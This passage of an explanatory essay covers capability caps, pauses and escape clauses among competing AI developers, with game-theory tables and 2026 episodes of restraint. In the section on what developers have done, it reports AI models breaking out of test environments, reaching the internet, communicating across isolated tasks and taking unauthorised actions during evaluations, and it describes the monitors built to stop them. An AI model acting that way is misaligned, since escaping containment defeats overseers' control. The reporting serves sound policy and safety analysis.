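# Unilateral, Conditional and Collective Limits on AI Capability among Competing Developers

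## What is a capability cap, and why does it matter whether rivals keep it?

A capability cap is a limit on the capability of the AI systems a developer will train or release. The developer may fix the limit once, or raise it as its safety work improves. A developer that keeps a cap still builds and sells AI systems, but it either does not train systems above the limit or does not release them.

Whether rivals keep a cap matters because several companies can build advanced AI. The frontier, meaning the capability of the most advanced AI system that any developer has at a given time, keeps advancing as long as one of them continues, so a company that stops may do little about the most dangerous system in the world. It may also lose its lead, which is the time a rival needs to reach its present capability. If it stops for longer than that and its rivals keep their speed, it falls behind. Dario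 Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

### What a cap can limit

Capability has no single measure, so anyone who writes a cap must choose what to measure. One option is training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will need before it starts, and outsiders can count chips more easily than they can measure skills. OpenAI once suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast their use of compute grows. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, quoted this suggestion and said that point had come. But compute is only a proxy for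 capability. Better training methods produce more capability from the same amount of compute, so capability could rise even if every developer kept to a compute cap.

A cap can instead name a dangerous capability that a system must not have. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of weapons advice. The tripwire, the capability that triggers the limit, is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This person is assumed to have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise.

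A threshold based on what a model can help people do is much closer to what people fear than a count of calculations, but much harder to measure. Nobody can test it directly, because the participants would have to make and release a weapon. Evaluators instead set people laboratory tasks with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties, or ask the model chemistry and biology questions. A model that fails the easy questions is probably far from the threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that a model is near it. A careful developer therefore leaves a buffer and acts when the tests suggest that the threshold is close. Anthropic tried for more than two years to run its safety policy on thresholds of this kind, and reported in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they were far more ambiguous than it expected.

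A cap can also be set on the speed of development. In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026); Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build more capable versions of themselves. A speed limit implies a capability ceiling for any given date, but that ceiling rises over time whether or not safety work has progressed.

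### Caps, halts and pacing

Unlike a halt, a cap lets some development continue. The signatories of the 2023 letter asked for a temporary cap at GPT-4's level, although the letter's title calls it a "pause". They wanted all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but to continue research on making existing systems safer and more accurate. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute added that the request covered neither AI research in general nor products already on the market. The signatories were somewhat vague about what the cap measured. The letter says "more powerful" and the FAQs say "larger", but a smaller model with better training can outperform a larger one.

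For a developer already at the limit, a capability cap is almost the same as a halt, because the developer cannot train a better model than it already has. A developer well below the limit may not be restricted by the cap for a year. The cap therefore restricts the leader most, which is one reason leaders care so much about who else accepts it.

Pacing means slowing, but not stopping, the advance of AI capability so that safety work keeps up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes it as companies taking adequate time to align their models (make them behave as their developers intend) and safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". A cap that rises as safety improves and a waiting period are both ways to pace development.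 A company could also pace itself without a stated limit, by moving staff from capability research to security.

### Who else has to keep it

In a hypothetical example, company A has a more capable AI system than company B, which is three months behind. A concludes that it can show its systems are safe only up to a certain level of capability.

Suppose A stops at that level and stays there whatever B does. This is a unilateral cap. If B keeps its old speed, it catches up after three months and then moves ahead, and from then on A's cap no longer limits the frontier.

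A might instead announce that it will stay at the level only while B trains nothing above it. This cap is conditional, so A needs a way to find out what B is doing. The wording of the condition also matters. If the promise lapses when B looks likely to pass the level, rather than when B has passed it, A may be released earlier and must judge what "likely" means. A term that lets A relax its own rules if B is less careful is an escape clause. A matching clause, by contrast, obliges A to be as careful as B once A has evidence of B's care.

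A collective cap binds both companies through an agreement, a regulation or a treaty, so neither can leave without breaking a promise or a law. The cap has to cover all the relevant developers, which is a demanding requirement. If a third company C can build equally capable systems and never signed, A and B together are in the position that A was in alone. The 2023 letter seems to recognize this. It asked for a pause that would be public, verifiable and inclusive of all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly.

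### Frontier safety frameworks

Companies have written their limits into frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out the safeguards each dangerous capability calls for. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. Sixteen companies promised such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation group METR. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks from frontier developers.

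The central promise is that if a model can do X, the company will delay release or development until safeguard Y is in place. The delay creates the cap. In the weapons example, Y has two parts. The company may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting weapons advice, and it must store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. Either part may be missing when the model is developed. When the Carnegie Endowment published the example in 2024, users could still get past models' refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, and anyone who had the weights could undo the refusal training completely.

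Suppose A has made this promise and tests show its next model approaching the tripwire. Without Y, A may not release or even store a model that crosses the tripwire, so it has to stop training before that point. The tripwire caps the capability of A's models until A has built Y, and the cap then rises to the next tripwire for which A has no safeguard. The level of the cap therefore depends on how quickly A's security and safeguards teams work, and the cap would never constrain a company that always had the required safeguards ready in time.

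The early frameworks differed in how firmly they set this ceiling. Under OpenAI's, as it stood in 2024, the company would release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and would develop further only those that it rated "high" or lower. It could therefore keep developing a "high" risk model that it could not release. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capability levels and possible safeguards but did not tie particular safeguards to particular levels. If a model reached a level early, the company would put work on hold or adopt "additional protocols", which could fall well short of a pause.

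An if-then promise caps capability only while the company remains willing to delay. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, dated 24 February 2026, saying that some safeguards make sense only if other companies match them. Williams and Freund note that the company lowered none of its existing protections. The later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

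More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised it, blamed rivalry, telling The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support tools for slowing automated AI development. Amodei's two essays followed that autumn.

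### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe the difficulty compactly. Suppose A and B each decide once whether to cap or to race, without seeing the other's decision. The numbers in each box rate the result for A and then for B, and higher is better. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own.

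The first table shows a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection.

| | B caps | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A caps** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B caps, A gets 3 by capping and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by capping and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is both companies racing, which gives each of them 1, although each would get 3 if both capped.

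The second table is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, and defection if not.

| | B caps | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A caps** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does best by copying B. If B caps, A gets 4 by capping and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by capping and 1 by racing. Joint restraint is now an equilibrium, because a company that abandoned it would drop from 4 to 3. The race is also an equilibrium, because a company that stopped alone would drop from 1 to 0. Two companies with these preferences can therefore still get stuck in a race, even though both would prefer joint restraint.

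A's expectations about B affect its best choice in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will cap, and let the payoffs measure the strength of A's preferences as well as their order. In the prisoner's dilemma, capping is worth 3*p* to A on average and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1, so racing is better by 1 however much A trusts B. In the assurance game, capping is worth 4*p* and racing 2*p* + 1, so A should cap if it thinks B is more likely than not to do so. This threshold rises as the payoff from capping alone falls. If that payoff were −4 instead of 0, A would need to be more than five-sixths sure that B would cap.

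The two games need different remedies. Good evidence about B may be enough in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma it is useless unless something also changes the payoffs. A penalty of 2 on racing would do this, since racing would then bring 2 against a capped rival and −1 against a racing one, both worse than capping. A conditional cap could also work if A could see B's choice and copy it at once, because B would then be choosing between 3 for both and 1 for both. In reality, A would discover B's breach only after a delay, called the monitoring lag, and B would receive 4 until then.

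The tables differ in the value of racing past a rival that has stopped. That value is high if the winner takes most of the market and the harm falls largely on other people, or if the company thinks the danger is small. It is low if an unsafe system would ruin its own maker along with everyone else. The companies' reluctance to go first is consistent with both tables, because capping alone brings 0 in each. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described intense competitive pressure against slowing down unilaterally, but one would expect that pressure in either game. Neither table fits a company that would stop even while its rivals raced, as Amodei writes that Anthropic would if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The behaviour of a company that was confident its rivals had capped would be better evidence. Later sections discuss which table fits AI.

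## What happens when one developer caps itself alone?

In both of the tables above, a company that caps while its rival races gets 0, its worst result. Developers give several reasons for expecting things to go that badly, and the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a compact statement of them. Suppose, the company writes, that one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went on training and deploying systems without strong ones. Then "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. With the intermediate steps filled in, the argument runs:

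1. When one developer stops, its rivals carry on at about their old speed.
2. Those rivals are less careful than the developer that stopped.
3. The developer that stopped loses revenue, staff and influence.
4. Its safety research suffers, because that work depends on money, skilled people and access to the most capable models.
5. So the world is less safe than if the developer had carried on.

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* also quotes the remark.

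The conclusion doesn't follow from the first premise alone. If rivals merely carry on, a lone cap achieves little, but it harms only the company that adopts it. The world becomes less safe only if the rivals are also careless or there is a real loss of safety research. Anthropic also concedes, in the version of its policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Within two months of that date, Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped some of their training, so there is now a little evidence to compare with the argument.

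### How far the frontier slips

Take a leader with a lead of *L* months that stops completely for *P* months while its rivals keep their speed. After *L* months the nearest rival reaches the level at which the leader stopped. If the leader restarts before then, it is still ahead, and the frontier runs *P* months later than it would have done. If the leader stays put for longer, the rival takes over the frontier and moves it forward at the usual rate, *L* months late. The frontier therefore slips by the smaller of *P* and *L*. With a lead of two months:

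| Length of pause | Frontier slips by | Leader restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 1 month ahead |
| 2 months | 2 months | level with its rival |
| 6 months | 2 months | 4 months behind |
| 12 months | 2 months | 10 months behind |

Each month of pause beyond the second puts the leader another month behind its rival without delaying the frontier any further. Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't raise the two-month limit on the delay. At half speed, a leader with the same two-month lead stays in front for four months instead of two, but when its rival draws level, the frontier is still only two months behind where it would have been. A developer that was never in the lead doesn't delay the frontier at all by stopping.

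These results depend on rivals keeping their speed, but rivals may slow down too, because followers learn from leaders. They read what leaders publish and train their own models on the outputs of leaders' models (a practice called distillation), and some steal from leaders. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

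Let *s* be the rivals' speed during the pause as a multiple of their old speed. In *P* months they make *sP* months of progress, of which the first *L* only bring them level with the leader. When the leader restarts, the frontier is behind where it would have been by *P* or *L* + (1 − *s*)*P* months, whichever is smaller. If rivals slowed to half speed because they had nothing to copy, a six-month pause from a two-month lead would set the frontier back by five months, and the leader would restart only one month behind. That would be a much better trade-off, but it seems unlikely for a company acting alone, because followers could keep copying the other leading companies. Lifland and colleagues were considering a slowdown of the whole American industry.

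Rivals could also speed up if the paused company's customers and researchers moved to them. If this made the rivals a quarter faster, the same six-month pause would set the frontier back by only half a month and leave the company five and a half months behind. If they became a third faster, the pause would not delay the frontier at all. Beyond that, it would bring the frontier forward, which is the clearest case of what Anthropic warns about. The break-even speed is 1 + *L*/*P*, so a longer pause needs a smaller boost to backfire. For a one-year pause by a company with a two-month lead, the break-even boost is about 17 percent.

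### How long the leads are

The value of *L* depends a good deal on who counts as a rival. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

On public benchmarks, the best Chinese model is closer than that, about three months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models whose weights anyone can download with the best proprietary ones. Each open-weight model's lag at release was the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model had first matched its score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93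 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag is close to the lead but not identical to it. Kimi scored 337 and the proprietary leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag is the time since a proprietary model scored 337, while the lead is the time Moonshot will need to reach 368. The two are equal only if Moonshot takes as long to get from 337 to 368 as the proprietary developers did. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a similar lag, about 4.4 months, but also estimates that the length of task open models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed ones. If that continued, the lead would be shorter than the lag. However, Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with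 private models, so the leaders could be further ahead than outsiders can see.

If an American developer caps itself alone, the relevant rival is the next American developer, and the developer's lead over it, *L*, is probably a few months at most. Even on a generous estimate of three months, a year-long cap would delay the frontier by three months and leave the company nine months behind.

### The estimate of two to three days

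Anthropic's delay of November 2026 was much less than a complete stop. The company postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and kept its other research going. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it says this is probably a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

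The number comes from the group's simulation of AI progress. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain how they calibrate it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The main quantity is effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so tripling both increases it ninefold. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute it would take to build an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their preferred method extrapolates from how much AI already speeds up engineers. They can change an assumption, such as when a training run starts or how soon researchers may use a new model, and see how far the milestones move. The number is a median because the simulated outcomes vary widely.

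A six-week delay sets Anthropic back only a few days because its researchers keep improving the algorithms and running smaller experiments in the meantime, and the postponed run can presumably use what they find. In the arithmetic above, Anthropic's *P* is nearer to 3 days than to 42.

The same forecasters expect Anthropic's 14-day waiting period to slow progress more than the training delay, even though it is shorter, because the wait recurs with each new model and the training delay happens only once. If the company kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They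 also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result checks the calculation but not the model. All these figures would change a great deal if AI sped up research by less than the forecasters think.

### What developers have actually done

Nearly all the known episodes of restraint date from the second half of 2026, but an earlier one concerned Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian site retelling a TIME investigation, Anthropic's testers feared the model might help terrorists make biological weapons. After hours of studying the results, they still weren't sure it was safe, and the company delayed the release by 10 days. A suspected capability caused the delay, so it was a release cap, but it was too short for a rival to have done much in response.

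OpenAI paused some of its model training in August 2026 for two reasons. In July its models had broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI platform, during an internal test. Separately, the company had found early signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability in its frontier safety framework. On 7 August Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that OpenAI was slowing the model because it could not rule this out. OpenAI gave both reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. It stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models. Its largest planned run was still on hold after that, while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI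 pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. The pause was therefore partly a cap, because of the Astra finding, and partly a repair after the break-in, and nobody outside OpenAI can say which of the two kept training on hold.

About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it, too, had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had reported two incidents in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Those incidents are enough to explain the pause, so it need not have been a response to its rival's. Some people in the industry instead credited the employees' July letter, and a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI wished that companies would slow down before losing control of anything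 next time.

OpenAI stopped work again from 20 September to 1 October, this time on training and evaluating its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the repairs. The company moved training into offline environments and had its strongest models attack the barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly isolated tasks.

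Anthropic's training delay in November looks much more like a cap. Amodei writes that no incident or suspected incident prompted it. The company had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and weight security than it had at the time, and it put off training until it could improve them. This resembles an if-then promise, except that Anthropic set a date for resuming, January, rather than a test it had to pass first. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects, while its current products stayed on sale. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This is the clearest cap of the year because it has no fixed end and depends on a missing safeguard.

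OpenAI published its answer, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and discussed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They were asking for common rules, which is different from matching a rival's delay.

Moonshot restrained itself in another way, by removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this had cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81. A company that publishes its weights has few other precautions available, since it can't add filters to copies that other people are running. The removal had little effect on the model's standing, as Kimi still led all open-weight models in December. It was also a weak cap, because the reduced score was still far above the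 33 percent that Moonshot's previous model had scored on the same test.

The longest delay of known length was six weeks, which is shorter than "a few months". Anthropic's argument describes a leader that stays stopped until a rival passes it, and none of these cases clearly fits that description. They do show that a company can stop for a while and still be at the frontier afterwards. Anthropic paused for several weeks in the summer and had the highest-scoring public model in December.

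### Careless rivals and lost business

The premise that rivals are less careful is hard to check from outside, but events in the summer of 2026 support it only weakly for the two leading companies. Nolan compared them and found them strikingly alike. Both had models break out of tests, traced the problem partly to reinforcement learning, brought in the evaluation group METR, and built automatic monitors. OpenAI's monitor alerts staff within 30 minutes and pauses the work if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic's blocks attempts to escape the test environment and ends the task. If the company that takes over the frontier is about as careful as the one that stopped, a lone pause gains a little delay without reducing safety. The premise may well hold for a third or fourth developer, but such a developer takes over the frontier only if the second one stops too.

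Each company may believe that its rivals are less careful, in which case none will stop, but they can't all be right. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defending Anthropic, supposed an 80 percent chance that things go well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60 percent chance if somebody else does. With those numbers, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But that conclusion depends on the 20-point gap, which the person running the company is least able to judge impartially.

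The evidence on lost revenue is mixed. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the training delay (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Investors were evidently not alarmed, but a six-week delay to a model that nobody can buy yet is a mild test. In a harsher test, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). The company was still ahead half a year later. However, the government then restricted OpenAI's models too, so customers had less reason to leave than if Anthropic had withdrawn its models by choice.

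A long cap would lose a company customers, because those who can already get much of their work done elsewhere for less will not wait long for its products to improve. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. How soon a company loses sales depends on the kind of cap. One that stops training but keeps selling loses little until a rival releases something better, which takes about as long as the company's lead, while one that withholds a better model it already has gives up that model's sales at once.

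Short pauses seem to help safety research, because staff who aren't preparing the next model have time for it. Anthropic reassigned 100 or more people in November, in addition to the roughly 150 product engineers it had moved to security work from April onwards. The damage that Anthropic fears would come later, once the company had less money for computing and its researchers were studying models that others had overtaken. No one knows how soon that would happen, but according to the arithmetic it can't start until the pause has lasted longer than the company's lead.

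The argument is strongest against an open-ended unilateral cap and weak against a pause of a few weeks. Kaplan objected to unilateral commitments, but Anthropic has still held back several times since giving up its own. However, nobody can plan around restraint that no commitment requires. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", with companies using the time to put serious preventative controls in place.

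### Reasons to act alone anyway

Amodei's main reply to the charge that one company can't change the field is what he calls the race to the top, in which companies compete on safety as they do on products. He presented it in September as a middle way between leaving AI to others and building it recklessly, and he explains the mechanism in the sequel. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and people who care about it apply for jobs there. When they accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and journalists sometimes exert the same pressure, and rivals can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

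If he is right, careful conduct can attract staff as well as drive them away, contrary to the third premise. The spread of frontier safety frameworks from Anthropic to its rivals gives the general idea some support. But adopting a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than halting. The commitment to stop training was the demanding part of Anthropic's framework, and Anthropic eventually withdrew it. Pressure from job candidates may be enough to spread documents, monitors and outside reviews, but it would have to be far stronger to make a company give up months of its lead.

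Amodei admits that the strategy involves a tension, because a leading company has more influence over others but also accelerates the whole field by being ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, builds on this admission to argue that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better practice and one towards superintelligence. Someone who thinks that even Anthropic's best practice falls far short will doubt that the improvement in practice justifies the acceleration, especially since Amodei also says that the strategy works, though less powerfully, from second place. If so, a company could slow down, lose the lead and keep much of its influence.

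A lone developer can also set an example by slowing down. It shows that slowing down is possible, works out how to do it, and makes its own warnings easier to believe. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice. Other developers were quick to voice support in September, though agreeing to slow down together is much easier than slowing down first. Amodei's first essay came out on a Saturday morning, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with it, in Parekh's account, although Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had argued against the idea two days before. Altman accepted that shifting focus to safety would have a downside but said it would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

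An example can also set the standard too low. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He had understood Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, which he thought far too fast, but revised the figure to 85 when he learned of the 14 days. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic was sacrificing anything, since it might just have finished pretraining a set of models and be spending the six weeks on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, somebody inside would expose a sham. An example is worth less to outsiders if they can't check it, and a rival looking for a reason to carry on will assume that the sacrifice isn't real.

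In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. When a single company pauses, its researchers may join a rival and speed it up, but people who follow Bengio's advice stop working for any frontier company. If enough of them left, every frontier developer would slow down at once. The likely objection is Anthropic's argument applied to a single person, that somebody less careful will replace them. Which effect is larger depends on what work they had been doing. Losing someone who trains more capable models slows a company down, while losing someone who tests them for danger makes it less careful, and the people most likely to listen to Bengio are probably over-represented in testing jobs. Their departure would also weaken Amodei's mechanism, which needs candidates who care about safety and are still willing to work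 for one of the companies.

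## What do developers promise to do depending on their rivals?

A developer that doesn't want to stop alone can promise restraint that depends on what its rivals do. The strength of such a promise depends on what evidence about rivals triggers it, who judges that evidence, what the company must then do, and what it must publish. The usual promise to halt, as METR describes it in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, depends only on the company's own models and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have added detailed clauses about competitors. OpenAI's main clause loosens a duty when a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's current clauses mostly create duties when rivals are careful or far behind.

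### OpenAI's promise to step aside

The oldest of these clauses is in OpenAI's Charter of 2018. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The company left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. It did not say who would judge whether a rival qualified, or promise an announcement.

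This clause restrains a developer that is behind. Suppose company B, three months behind company A, had made this promise and judged that A qualified. A could then pause for longer than three months without B overtaking it, which could delay the frontier by more than A's lead. But B and every other close rival would have to accept that A was both ahead and careful.

The promise's present status is unclear. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) listed the company's guiding principles without repeating the promise, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before it goes further. That might involve a halt, but this is only a forecast, and Altman specifies no trigger and commits nobody to act. By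 November OpenAI was arguing that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to stop competing. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company now wants laboratories to agree on limits, with safeguards required before each step up, which would be a collective cap rather than a promise to a rival that is ahead.

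### OpenAI's escape clause

The escape clause in OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), refers to two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model with "High" capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying such a model. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient at that level.

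The escape clause covers the possibility that another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, so a suspicion or a forecast isn't enough. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on four conditions:

1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
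2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
4. It shares information to validate that claim.

Decisions under the clause follow the framework's ordinary procedure and do not require any outsider's agreement. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

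The third condition is weak if the careless rival has hardly any safeguards, because OpenAI then needs only slightly more than the rival has. The first condition then matters more, and whether OpenAI meets it depends on how the two models compare. Suppose that a rival's unprotected system has raised the yearly chance of a severe attack from 1 percent to 5 percent. If OpenAI's model offers attackers about as much help, removing some of its safeguards might raise the chance only to 5.1 percent, and OpenAI could argue that the increase isn't meaningful. It could not argue this if its model were clearly more capable and the chance would rise to 8 percent. The clause is therefore less useful to a company with a large lead than to one whose rivals have caught up.

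Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a deployment's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other developers' models that have crossed the thresholds, and any public evidence of how those developers protect them. The four conditions don't apply to this assessment, so a rival's weak safeguards could count in favour of a release without OpenAI announcing any adjustment, although the company promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

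OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* called the framework a living document, and OpenAI has been preparing to rewrite it. The company had expected to revise it before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level first. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that the framework would evolve, without mentioning the escape clause. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical under the existing framework. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers research, internal deployment, external deployment and incidents but has no part devoted to rivals, so the April 2025 clause appears to stand.

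Using it would not release OpenAI from every limit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and it has no exception for cases where rivals are careless.

In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That requirement applies whatever rivals do. The escape clause also covers Critical models, but it could only have let OpenAI resume sooner.

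### Anthropic's earlier escape clauses

Before February 2026, Anthropic also had a general duty, which it describes as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made an exception for extreme emergencies. Anthropic said it could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions, in consultation with governments, if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent.

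Version 2.0, from October 2024, had a much broader exception. It applied if any other frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, reasoning that it would add little to the total risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

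This was easier to use than OpenAI's clause because Anthropic could act before the rival had crossed the threshold and did not have to stay more careful than the rival. Version 3.0 removed the general commitment to pause, for the reasons described in the previous section, so an exception was no longer needed. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic explains when its rivals' actions will lead it to follow those recommendations or similar ones.

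### What counts as "highly capable"

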